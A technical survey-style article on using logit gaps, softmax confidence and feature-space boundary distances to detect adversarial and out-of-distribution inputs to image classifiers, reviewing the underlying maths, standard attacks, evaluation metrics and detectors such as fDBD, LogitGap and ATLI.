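# Logit gaps and softmax-boundary distance as signals for detecting adversarial inputs

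## What a logit gap measures and how a detector is judged

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Its last layer computes one number per class, the *logit* of that class, and the class with the highest logit becomes the label. The *logit gap*, which many papers call the logit margin, is the highest logit minus the second highest. The smaller the gap, the closer the top two classes are to a tie.

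The network already computes the logits, so finding the gap takes almost no extra computation. Since about 2016, researchers have tried to use the gap, or distances derived from it, to flag suspicious inputs. The idea is that inputs that have been tampered with, or that belong to none of the classes, tend to lie close to a *decision boundary*, the set of points where two classes tie for the highest logit. How well this works depends heavily on how "close" is defined and which inputs the detector should flag.

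### Logits, softmax and the gap

Logits can be any real numbers. To get probabilities, the network applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

The total is the same for every class, so it cancels when one probability is divided by another:

$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = e^{z_i - z_j}.$$

A logit gap of 2 makes the top class $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as probable as the runner-up, whatever the other logits are. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, call these logit differences pairwise log-odds, and each one is the logarithm of the odds between two classes. Adding the same constant to every logit changes neither the differences nor the probabilities.

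If a classifier with three classes outputs logits of 6, 4 and 1, the gap between the two largest is 2, and softmax gives probabilities of about 0.8756, 0.1185 and 0.0059.

The 0.8756 here is the *maximum softmax probability*, or MSP, the most common confidence score. It is close kin to the gap, but the two can come apart. Dividing the softmax formula through by the winner's exponential gives

$$\text{MSP} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq i} e^{-(z_i - z_j)}},$$

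and the gap fixes only the largest term of that sum. With ten classes and a gap of 2, the MSP is 0.88 if eight of the nine rivals are far behind, and 0.45 if all nine tie for second place. With a thousand classes it can fall below 0.01 at the same gap.

### Three distances to the boundary

A logit gap of 2 is a difference between two scores. Converting it to a distance requires choosing a space to measure in, which can be the space of the logits, the features that enter the last layer, or the images.

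If the logits are treated as the coordinates of a point, the shortest move that makes the top two equal is to lower the first and raise the second by half the gap each. This move has length $\text{gap}/\sqrt{2}$. In the example, 6, 4, 1 becomes 5, 5, 1, a move of length $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. No shorter move closes the gap, because a displacement $\Delta$ of the logits changes the difference between any two of them by at most $|\Delta_i| + |\Delta_j|$, which is at most $\sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|$ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

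Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove that any change to an image that flips the label must move the logits by at least $\text{gap}/\sqrt{2}$. Bounding the two logits separately would give only gap/2, and they show that the $\sqrt{2}$ version is tight. Because the result makes no assumption about the network, it does not determine how large a change to the image is needed to move the logits that far.

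Feature space is one step closer to the image. The last layer is linear, so that $z_j = w_j \cdot h + b_j$, where $h$ is the vector of features the earlier layers have produced and $w_j$ is the weight vector of class $j$. The difference between two logits is then also linear in $h$. It falls fastest if one moves $h$ straight against $w_i - w_j$, and it falls at the rate $\|w_i - w_j\|$. The distance from $h$ to the tie between the predicted class $i$ and a rival $j$ is therefore

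$$d_{ij} = \frac{z_i - z_j}{\|w_i - w_j\|},$$

and the *feature-space boundary distance* is the smallest of these over all rivals.

The denominator can change which rival class has the nearest boundary. Suppose that in the example the weight vectors of the second and third classes differ from the winner's by vectors of norm 4 and 20. The distances to their boundaries are then $2/4 = 0.5$ and $5/20 = 0.25$, so the third class has the nearest boundary, even though softmax gives it a probability of only 0.6%. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* that the gap is proportional to the feature-space distance only if all pairs of class weights are equally far apart. In logit space, the gap is always proportional to the distance because the denominator is $\sqrt{2}$ for every pair of classes.

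Liu and Qin (2023), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, prove that the formula gives the exact distance to the nearest boundary and a lower bound on the distance to each of the others. In the example, moving 0.25 towards the third class can shrink the winner's lead over the second class by at most $4 \times 0.25 = 1$, from 2 to 1, so the third class does take over at that point. But moving 0.5 towards the second class could shrink the lead over the third by as much as $20 \times 0.5 = 10$, and that lead is only 5. The third class may already have overtaken both, in which case the input must move farther than 0.5 before the network predicts the second class. In practice, Liu and Qin measured the error at under 1.5%.

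Someone who wants to attack a classifier does not get to move features, though. They have to change the image. The *input-space boundary distance* is the size of the smallest change to the input that changes the predicted class, and for deep networks nobody can compute it exactly at reasonable cost. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, warn that margins in the output and margins in the input are "very different" things despite the shared name, and they approximate the second by pretending that the logits are linear around the image $x$. The same reasoning as in feature space then gives

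$$\tilde d_{ij} = \frac{z_i - z_j}{\|\nabla_x (z_i - z_j)\|},$$

with the gradient of the logit difference in place of the weight difference. If one measures the change to the image by its ordinary Euclidean length (the $\ell_2$ norm), the denominator is a Euclidean length too. If one measures it by the largest change to any single pixel (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

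Many networks are piecewise linear. Liu and Chan (2022), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness From The Perspective of Effective Margin Regularization*, write such a network as $W(x)\,x + b(x)$, with a weight matrix that depends on which units are active for the image. The linear estimate is exact within one linear piece, but the nearest boundary may well lie in another piece, and then the estimate can be too large or too small.

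*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) refines the linear estimate by repeating it. The method linearises the network, steps to the nearest boundary of the linear version, linearises again at the new point, and stops when the label changes. Because the iteration tends to land right on the boundary, the method stretches the final change by 2% to cross it. The search is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change, so it gives an upper bound on the distance. Even this bound is alarmingly small on GoogLeNet, an image network of that period, where the average change had a length of about 0.2% of the length of the image.

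### The scaling problem

Multiplying all logits by 3 changes the gap and the MSP but not the classifier's decisions. In the example, the logits become 18, 12 and 3. The predicted class stays the same, and any two classes still tie for exactly the same inputs, but the gap rises from 2 to 6 and the MSP from 0.876 to 0.998. Multiplying the original logits by one half instead lowers the MSP to 0.69.

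The feature-space and input-space distances are immune to this, since numerator and denominator grow together. In the example the leads of 6 and 15 now stand over weight differences of norm 12 and 60, and the distances are still 0.5 and 0.25. (The logit-space distance does triple, because the logit space itself has been stretched.)

Ordinary training can have an effect similar to multiplying the logits by 3. Networks learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct class. Liu and Chan explain that once a network classifies a training image correctly, it can lower the loss further by inflating the logits without moving the boundary. They trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With a very weak penalty, the network classified 98.3% of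 test images correctly, but only 4.7% under attack. With a penalty a hundred times stronger, it classified 96.5% correctly, and 48.4% under the same attack. The average normalised distance to the boundary was 0.79 in the first case and 1.31 in the second, a difference that accuracy on unattacked images would not have revealed.

Within one network, multiplying the logits by a common factor doesn't change the ranking of inputs by gap. But it does change the size of the gaps, so a threshold of, say, 3 that works on one network has no meaning on the next. With more than two classes, rescaling can change the ranking by MSP, although Kalita and Singh remark that it doesn't. For example, one image's top logit might lead its nearest rival by 1, with the third class far behind, while another's leads two rivals by 1.2 each. Their MSPs are 0.73 and 0.62. Multiplying the logits by ten makes the second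 image's MSP very slightly higher than the first's.

The more serious problem is that the scale can vary between images in the same network. For example, two images with pixel values between 0 and 1 might each have a gap of 2. If the gradient of the logit difference has an absolute sum of 100 at the first image and 1,000 at the second, the estimated distances are 0.02 and 0.002 per pixel, or about five brightness steps out of 255 and half a step. The second image therefore takes about a tenth as much change to flip, even though the gaps are equal. A detector that uses the raw gap in place of input-space distance relies on the two ranking images in roughly the same order. Ngnawé and colleagues call this condition margin consistency, and some networks meet it much better than others.

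### Four things a detector might look for

Papers in this area use "detection" for at least four tasks, and a score that works well for one can be useless for another.

An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input is of a kind absent from the training data, and it can occur without an attacker. For example, if a network has learned to classify ten kinds of animals and vehicles, none of its labels is correct for a photograph of a house number. Liu and Qin define an OOD input as any input that does not come from the distribution behind the training data.

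A *misclassified* input is an ordinary one that the network gets wrong, such as a truck that it labels as a car. Kalita and Singh review earlier comparisons and describe the MSP, the logit gap and similar simple scores as hard to beat at detecting these errors, while scores computed from the features are aimed more at OOD inputs.

A *vulnerable* input is unaltered and its label may well be correct, but some small alteration would change that label. In the notation of Ngnawé and colleagues, its input-space boundary distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the size of the largest alteration being considered. For an ordinary network, the category is of little use because nearly every input is vulnerable. Roth and colleagues attacked a network with 96.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, by changing each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness steps, and its accuracy fell to 2.6%.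 The category becomes useful when developers train the network on attacked images (*adversarial training*), because only some inputs are then vulnerable.

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered by a small amount so that the classifier mislabels it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) defines the condition as $\mathcal{D}(x, x') \leq \varepsilon$ with $x'$ mislabeled, where $\mathcal{D}$ is some measure of the difference between the original image $x$ and the altered image $x'$.

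Much of the intuition behind the logit gap rests on treating vulnerable inputs as if they were adversarial. A clean image close to a boundary is easy to attack, so a small gap is good evidence of vulnerability, but it shows at most that somebody could attack the image. An attacked image has already crossed the boundary, and the definition of an adversarial input doesn't require it to stay close. Its gap can therefore be large, depending on the attack method.

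### What attackers do

Carlini and colleagues ask anyone who proposes a defence to state a *threat model*, which specifies what the attacker wants, what they may change, and what they know. The attacker may want any wrong label (an *untargeted* attack) or a particular one (a *targeted* attack). A *perturbation budget* $\varepsilon$, the largest alteration allowed in a stated norm, usually limits what they may change. A budget of 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm lets the attacker shift every pixel by up to 8 brightness steps. An $\ell_2$ budget limits the Euclidean length of the change, so the attacker can alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. Carlini and colleagues concede that such budgets match real threats poorly, but argue that a system that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks.

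The standard attack is *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of the field. The attacker starts at a random point within the budget around the original image and repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L)\right).$$

Each step of the attack computes how each pixel affects the loss $L$ on the correct label, then changes every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. If the result is outside the budget, the projection $\Pi$ moves it back to the edge. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around single images. The final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

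PGD uses its whole perturbation budget to raise the loss, which keeps rising after the image crosses the decision boundary, as the wrong class's logit moves further above the correct one's. The result can be an image with a wrong label and a large logit gap. A bound on how sharply the network responds to changes in its input, called a *Lipschitz constant*, limits how large the gap can get.

A *minimal-distortion attack*, such as DeepFool, instead searches for the smallest alteration that changes the label. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes DeepFool as stopping as soon as the label changes, so the altered image sits just across the boundary, with a gap close to zero. A threshold on the gap should catch these images easily, so testing only against them would make the threshold look very effective.

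The Carlini–Wagner attack shows that this success means little by itself. In the form that Roth and colleagues give, the attacker minimises the size of the alteration plus a penalty that keeps falling until the target class's logit exceeds every other class's by $\kappa$. The attack ends at the boundary when $\kappa = 0$ and at a gap of about 5 when $\kappa = 5$. The attacker can therefore choose the gap directly, though a larger gap requires a larger alteration.

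In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the network and all its weights, while in a *black-box* attack they can at most send queries. An *adaptive attack* is designed with the detector in mind. If the detector flags small gaps, the attacker keeps altering the input until the gap clears the threshold. If it also flags suspiciously large gaps, they aim for a gap between the two thresholds. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defender should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, since an algorithm may not stay secret, and they consider tests against attackers who are unaware of the defence to be "of very limited utility". This standard is harsh, but it seems right for a signal as easy to manipulate as the logit gap.

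How to handle a flagged input is a separate decision from how to detect one. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, describe a common arrangement in which the classifier stays unchanged and a detector in front of it either lets the answer through or refuses the input. A refused upload goes to a human moderator, a refused face at an entrance triggers a request for a second proof of identity, and a refused camera frame makes a car fall back on a safe stop. In their setup, the defender chooses and announces the budget $\varepsilon$, and they make no claim about attackers who exceed it.

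### Counting hits and false alarms

A detector gives each input a score and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of target inputs it flags, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of clean inputs it flags. Researchers usually set the threshold on validation images to give a chosen FPR, such as 1% or 5%. *PASA* (2024), a paper on a detector of adversarial images, warns that the FPR on new images will probably differ, so it reports the measured FPR alongside the TPR.

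If a detector flags small gaps, raising its threshold can catch more attacks but can also cause more false alarms. Suppose three attacked images have gaps of 0.5, 1 and 6, and three clean ones have gaps of 3, 5 and 8. A threshold of 2 catches two of the three attacks with no false alarms. Catching the third requires a threshold above 6, which also flags at least two of the three clean images.

The *AUROC*, or area under the receiver operating characteristic (the curve of TPR against FPR), summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that a random target input scores as more suspicious than a random clean one. In the small example, the attacked image has the smaller gap in seven of the nine pairs of an attacked and a clean image, so the AUROC is $7/9 \approx 0.78$. A score that carries no information has an AUROC of 0.5. A value *below*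 0.5 means that the order is backwards. For example, if attacked images tend to have larger gaps than clean ones, a detector that flags small gaps does worse than chance. Many papers also report the FPR at the threshold where the TPR is 95%, because a good AUROC can hide a bad trade-off at the threshold where someone would actually run the detector.

The usefulness of an alarm depends heavily on how common attacks are, which none of these numbers reflects. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, a detector with a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 1%, which would be an excellent result in most of this literature, flags 99 of the 100 attacks in a million inputs. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean inputs, so only about 1% of its 10,098 alarms are real. For half of the alarms to be real at the same TPR, the FPR would have to fall to roughly one in 10,000.

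Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that when intrusions are rare, even a low false positive rate can make most of a detector's alarms false. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) repeats his example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test with a 1% false positive rate. It reports that its own detector of malicious commands produced far more false alarms than expected for the same reason. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most intrusion detectors built on machine learning still raise a false alarm on about one harmless event in a hundred, and only rare exceptions reach one in a thousand.

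Unlike AUROC, *precision*, the share of alarms that are real, depends on how rare attacks are. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) calculates it for defences against fraudulent calls. When 1% of interactions are attacks, a defence that stops 90% of them and disturbs 1% of harmless ones has a precision of 47.6%. When 0.1% are attacks, its precision falls to about 8%, while its AUROC is unchanged. Because the true rate of attacks is uncertain, the paper recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of rates. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) suggests computing the area under the curve only up to false positive rates that are tolerable in practice. If one input in 10,000 were an attack, that would exclude nearly all of the curve that an ordinary AUROC averages over.

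## Boundary distance as a signal of out-of-distribution inputs

A classifier must label every image, including one that belongs to none of its classes. Such an image often lies closer to the decision boundary than a familiar one, so a detector can use a short distance as a sign that the input is out of distribution. Liu and Qin built fDBD (fast Decision Boundary based OOD Detector) on this idea. It measures distances in feature space, works on an already trained network and has no settings to tune.

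### From one distance to an average

fDBD doesn't stop at the nearest boundary. It takes the distance from the features $h$ to the boundary of every class except the predicted class $i$, averages these distances, and divides by the distance between $h$ and the mean $\mu$ of the training features:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{C-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{d_{ij}}{\|h - \mu\|},$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. A low score marks the input as OOD. In the earlier three-class example, the distances were 0.5 and 0.25, which average 0.375. If the features lie 3 units from the training mean, the score is 0.125.

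The formula for $d_{ij}$ only requires $j$'s logit to reach $i$'s and ignores whether a third class has a higher logit than both. As in the earlier example, it can therefore underestimate the distance to every class but the nearest. With a linear last layer, the region where $j$ has the highest logit is convex, because it is an intersection of half-spaces, one per rival class. Liu and Qin instead justify the relaxation by saying that this region is non-convex in general. The relaxation is useful because the exact distance has no simple formula and would require a small optimisation for every class.

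Liu and Qin obtained their error figure of under 1.5% by comparing the formula's distances with those from a Carlini–Wagner attack on the features. The true distance lies between the formula's estimate, which can only be too short, and the attack's, which can only be too long. The attack took 992 milliseconds per image and class, while the formula added no measurable time to the classifier's 0.53 milliseconds per image.

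Dividing by the distance from the training mean corrects for the fact that features far from the mean tend to be far from the boundaries too, whether or not the image is familiar. Without this correction, an OOD image whose features are far from the mean can have the same average boundary distance as a familiar image whose features are close to it. In the idealised model that Liu and Qin analyse, all boundaries pass through the mean, so doubling the distance from the mean doubles every boundary distance and leaves the score unchanged. In a real network this is only roughly true.

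They tested the division on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, against four sets of OOD images. It raised the AUROC from 0.905 to 0.937 on the plants and animals of iNaturalist and from 0.868 to 0.921 on Textures, but by little more than 0.01 on the two sets of scenes. The distance from the mean was nearly useless as a score on its own, with AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.59. On iNaturalist and Textures, OOD features tended to lie slightly farther from the mean than ImageNet features, so dividing by the distance lowered their scores more, which is consistent with the larger gains there.

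In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Relative Angles*, Demirel, Fumero and Locatello (2024) argue that fDBD's division is the wrong correction. They draw a triangle between the training mean, the features and the nearest point on the boundary between two classes. For that boundary, fDBD's ratio is one side divided by another, which by the law of sines equals $\sin\theta / \sin\alpha$, where $\theta$ is the angle at the mean and $\alpha$ is the angle at the boundary point. Because $\sin\alpha$ looks similar for CIFAR-10 and texture images, they drop it and use only $\theta$, taking its largest value over all classes.

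The similarity of $\sin\alpha$ on the two sets is weak evidence that it does harm, because Liu and Qin's distance from the mean was also close to chance on its own, yet dividing by it helped. The benchmark is better evidence, since the angle score had the best average result of the twelve methods that Demirel and colleagues compared across nine ImageNet networks, and it came first on five of those networks.

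### Why OOD inputs tend to lie nearer

Training rewards a network for scoring the correct class far above the others, so the features of each class cluster well inside that class's region. Training doesn't do this for other kinds of images. Liu and Qin prove, for a simplified case, that OOD features lie closer to the class boundary on average. They assume that each class is a round Gaussian cluster, that the cluster centres are arranged symmetrically around the overall mean, and that OOD features lie more than two standard deviations from every centre. The result follows because, at a fixed distance from the overall mean, features get steadily closer to the boundary as they move from a cluster's centre towards another class.

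The proof's assumption already contains much of its conclusion. If a network was trained on dogs but not wolves, it may well map a photograph of a wolf to the middle of the dog cluster, far from any boundary, and the proof does not apply to that case.

The logits of real networks show the same tendency. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou et al., 2025) reports average logits for a network trained on CIFAR-10. The top logit averaged 9.02 for CIFAR-10 images, 7.69 for CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs of other kinds of objects, and 5.51 for the house numbers of SVHN. The average of the other nine logits rose from −0.12 to 0.40 and then 0.84. The top class's average lead over the rest therefore shrank from 9.14 to 7.29 and then 4.67. CIFAR-100 images resemble the training data more than house numbers do, and their lead is correspondingly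 closer to that of CIFAR-10.

Two sets of inputs can differ in their average distance to the boundary and still overlap heavily. In one check with MNIST digits as the in-distribution images and Fashion-MNIST clothing images as the OOD ones, the mean distances were 5.86 and 4.77. How well this difference of 1.09 separates the sets depends on the spread within each. If the distances in both sets were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, a random clothing image would lie farther from the boundary than a random digit in about 6% of pairs. With a standard deviation of 2, this would happen in about 35% of pairs, and no threshold could separate the sets cleanly.

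### How well fDBD detects them

Papers on OOD detection usually count familiar images as the positives, the reverse of the convention used so far. Their "FPR95" is the share of OOD images the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. This is the same as the miss rate at a 5% false alarm rate, which is the label used in the table. The figures are Liu and Qin's averages over four OOD sets for each of two networks.

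| Score | CIFAR-10: AUROC | CIFAR-10: missed at 5% false alarms | ImageNet: AUROC | ImageNet: missed at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.901 | 60.8% | 0.820 | 67.0% |
| Energy | 0.918 | 44.9% | 0.862 | 58.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.870 | 36.4% | 0.552 | 87.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.942 | 33.7% | 0.850 | 54.0% |
| fDBD | 0.942 | 31.1% | 0.893 | 51.2% |

Energy is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. The Mahalanobis score measures the distance from the class means, scaled by the features' covariance. The nearest-neighbour score measures the distance to the closest training features.

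On CIFAR-10, fDBD misses about half as many OOD images as the MSP, but hardly fewer than nearest neighbours. Its lead is clearer on ImageNet, though it still misses about half of the OOD images there. These results are averages, and performance varies widely between OOD sets. On ImageNet, fDBD misses 40% of the iNaturalist images and nearest neighbours miss 59%, but for textures fDBD misses 37.5% and nearest neighbours miss only 12%. Comparing images directly with the training features may work better for textures because a texture fills the whole image with a pattern that few training photographs resemble.

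How a network represents images can affect detection more than the choice of score. Liu and Qin also trained a CIFAR-10 network with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space. fDBD's miss rate fell from 31.1% to 11.9%, and a nearest-neighbour score had a miss rate of 12.2% on the same network. In another test, they applied Scale, which rescales the features before the score is computed. Energy, a simple logit score, then had an AUROC of 0.957 on ImageNet and fDBD had 0.956, so fDBD no longer had an advantage.

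fDBD is also more likely to flag familiar images as out-of-distribution when they are in poor condition. When Liu and Qin replaced the clean CIFAR-10 images with versions that had mild noise, blur, weather effects or digital distortion, the AUROC fell from 0.942 to 0.919, and at the next level of corruption it fell to 0.909. The drop is small, but fDBD would raise more false alarms on images from a camera with a dirty lens.

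### Looking past the runner-up

Liu and Qin also computed the score from only the $k$ nearest boundaries. Results were worst with the nearest boundary alone and improved as $k$ grew to include all classes. The distances to the boundaries of unlikely classes evidently carry information too, and the plain logit gap leaves it out because it considers only one competing class.

Liang and colleagues apply the same idea directly to the logits, without the weight vectors. Their score, LogitGap, sorts the logits from largest to smallest, $z'_1 \geq z'_2 \geq \dots$, and averages the top logit's lead over the next $N-1$:

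$$\text{LogitGap}_N = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j=2}^{N} \left( z'_1 - z'_j \right).$$

LogitGap equals the logit gap only when $N = 2$. For logits of 6, 4 and 1, the logit gap is 2, while LogitGap with $N = 3$ averages the top logit's leads over the other two, 2 and 5, to give 3.5. By default, Liang and colleagues set $N$ to 20% of the classes when there are many. They can also choose $N$ using 100 familiar images and artificial OOD features, which they make by mixing the features of two images and adding noise. For ImageNet, this gave $N = 88$, compared with the default of 200.

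LogitGap detected OOD images better than *margin sampling* in a test on CLIP, a network that classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. Margin sampling uses the difference between the top two probabilities, and researchers in active learning use it to choose images for labelling. With ImageNet's classes and three OOD sets, the average AUROC was 0.794 for LogitGap and 0.679 for margin sampling. At a 5% false alarm rate, LogitGap missed 74.9% of the OOD images and margin sampling missed 89.8%.

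LogitGap differs from margin sampling in two ways, because it uses logits instead of probabilities and many rivals instead of one. Varying $N$ changes only the number of rivals. On ImageNet, LogitGap missed 82% to 83% of the images in each OOD set at the smallest $N$ that Liang and colleagues tried, 72% to 77% with $N$ near 100, and 76% to 81% with nearly all classes. The effect was much stronger on a version with 100 classes, where the miss rate fell from about 76% at the smallest $N$ to between 43% and 46% with $N$ around 20. A good part of the improvement over margin sampling therefore seems to come from using more rivals than just the runner-up.

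LogitGap's advantage over the MSP is much smaller on ordinary classifiers. Liang and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.906 for LogitGap and 0.898 for the MSP on a network trained on CIFAR-10. On one trained on ImageNet, the figures are 0.847 and 0.846, though LogitGap misses slightly fewer OOD images at the 5% threshold.

They also prove a theorem that LogitGap misses no more OOD images than the MSP, provided that the *temperature*, a number that divides the logits before softmax, exceeds $2(K-1)$ for $K$ classes. For ImageNet that means a temperature above 1,998. Softmax is then almost flat, and the top probability is approximately

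$$p_1 \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{z'_1 - \bar z}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\bar z$ is the average of all the logits and $\tau$ the temperature. This ranks images by the top logit's lead over the average, which is the ranking that LogitGap gives when $N = K$. At such temperatures the two scores are almost the same detector, so the theorem says little about the MSP as people normally use it.

### How many logits, and with which sign

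Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, sorted the logits of 1,000-class networks by size and examined each position separately. They plot the distributions for two networks. In both, the second-largest logit overlapped heavily between familiar and OOD images, while the 190th and 900th separated them about as well as the largest. The 350th separated them in only one of the two networks.

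The ATLI method therefore chooses the positions for each network. It makes artificial OOD examples by blending pairs of training images equally and by sampling unusual points in feature space, then keeps the 10% of positions that best separate these examples from the training images. It puts the logits at each position on a common scale, gives each chosen position a plus or minus sign, and adds the average of the signed logits to the largest logit.

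The signs matter because LogitGap always subtracts the lower logits, on the assumption that they are higher for OOD images. That was true in the networks that Liang and colleagues measured, but Shijo and colleagues found that it isn't true of every network. The MSP in effect subtracts the other logits from the largest, while Energy adds them. On a ResNet-50d, subtracting gave a lower miss rate (77.8%) than adding (86.1%). On MobileNetV3, a compact network, the miss rate was 75.0% for the MSP, 66.4% for the largest logit alone and 64.3% for Energy, so a score built on the gap discards useful evidence for that network.

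Averaged over six networks and six OOD sets, ATLI missed 47.8% of OOD images, compared with 54.5% for the largest logit alone and 56.4% for Energy. Accuracy improved quickly with the first few added positions, then declined on almost every network as more were added. The positions don't have to be chosen very precisely, since ATLI missed 50.2% when it used the 10th to the 80th on every network. Shijo and colleagues and Liang and colleagues thus agree that it is best to use more than one rival but not all of them, at least with hundreds of classes. The exception is fDBD, which kept improving up to 999 boundaries, perhaps because it divides each lead by the distance between the class weights.

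### When boundary scores lead and when they trail

Papers that propose a score tend to test it where it does well. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) proposed no new score and compared 22 existing ones in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. They trained networks on four datasets of small images and used CLIP to sort the OOD datasets into near, mid and far by how much they differed from the training images. Images of house numbers, for example, are mid for a network trained on CIFAR-10. For each combination of training set and OOD group, they looked for the scores that were statistically indistinguishable from the best.

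On convolutional networks, the best scores depended on how far out of distribution the images were. For near-OOD images, Energy and the largest logit most consistently performed best. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier call these scores "margin-based", although neither subtracts the logit of a competing class. For mid- and far-OOD images, fDBD and a score that compares features with class prototypes were also among the best, as was a nearest-neighbour score for far-OOD images. For finding familiar images with wrong labels, the MSP and other probability-based scores were best.

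On vision transformers, which split an image into patches and relate them to each other, fDBD was no longer among the top methods. Most of the top methods there measured how much of an image's features lies outside the directions in which the training features vary. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier connect this with *neural collapse*, the tendency of a well-trained network's features to form tight clusters whose centres line up with the class weights. On their measure of mismatch between centres and weights, the convolutional networks scored between 0.03 and 0.13 and the transformers between 0.85 and 1.27. If the clusters are loose and aren't aligned with the class weights, the boundaries poorly indicate where the training data lie.

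The link is a correlation, and the transformers had been pretrained on other data and then fine-tuned, so architecture isn't the only difference. Liu and Qin's test on a transformer is less discouraging, with an average AUROC of 0.929 for fDBD and 0.928 for ViM, which combines the Energy score with the size of the residual, the part of an input's features that lies outside the main directions of the training features. But that network classified ImageNet, while Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's main comparison uses smaller datasets. Someone with a fine-tuned transformer should probably test a residual score before relying on fDBD.

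### Inputs that nobody has optimised

All of these results depend on nobody having altered the OOD images to change their scores. A photograph of a house number lands near a boundary because the network was not trained to classify it, and nobody has adjusted its pixels to move it elsewhere. The closest these benchmarks come to an adversarial test is ImageNet-O, a set of photographs that people selected because classifiers mislabel them with high confidence, but they could select only from existing images.

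An attacker with access to the network can raise the fDBD and LogitGap scores in the same way as the plain logit gap. Both scores are computed entirely from the features or logits, so the attacker can follow their gradients until the image scores as more in-distribution than many genuine images on both.

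## Thresholds on the logits of a single input

The simplest detector of attacked images runs the classifier once, computes a number from the logits and compares it with a threshold. Researchers proposed several such detectors between 2016 and 2019, but they disagreed about whether attacks raise or lower the number. One group looked for unusually low confidence, another found unusually low logits, and a third found unusually high logits. These measurements are compatible because the attacks used different losses and stopped at different points.

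### Attacks that stop at 50% confidence

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) showed that correctly classified images tend to have a higher maximum softmax probability (MSP) than misclassified or out-of-distribution ones. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) then applied the same idea to attacks. If an attacker alters an image step by step until a chosen wrong class reaches a probability of about 50%, the image's MSP is about 0.5. On many tasks, clean images usually have a higher MSP, so a threshold can separate the two.

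A probability of 50% also keeps the logit gap small. With ten classes, the gap is 0 if one other class has the remaining 50%, and $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ if the remaining 50% is split equally among the other nine.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also describe a score that uses the whole softmax output. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the uniform distribution $u$, which gives every class the same probability:

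$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,u) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln(K p_i).$$

The score is 0 when all $K$ classes are equally probable and $\ln K$ when one class has all the probability. With ten classes, the maximum is 2.30, an output split equally between two classes scores 1.61, and one with 99% on a single class and the rest spread evenly scores 2.22. A low score, like a low MSP, is suspicious because it means the probability is spread over several classes.

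They say such images are "often easily distinguishable" from clean ones but give no detection rate for either score. The AUROCs in their paper are for other detectors, which examine the pixels or try to reconstruct the image.

### Low logits on attacked digits

Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, measured the logits themselves. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST to 99.65% accuracy and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the basic iterative method (BIM) and DeepFool. FGSM takes one large step along the sign of the loss gradient, while BIM takes many small steps of the same kind, much like PGD without the random start. Aigrain and Detyniecki kept only the attacked images that the network misclassified.

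The largest logit averaged 16.5 for clean digits, 10.8 for digits attacked with BIM, 8.8 with FGSM and 3.4 with DeepFool. The smallest logit was also lower for attacked digits. Aigrain and Detyniecki suggest that an attack can raise the target class's probability more easily by lowering the other logits than by raising the target's own.

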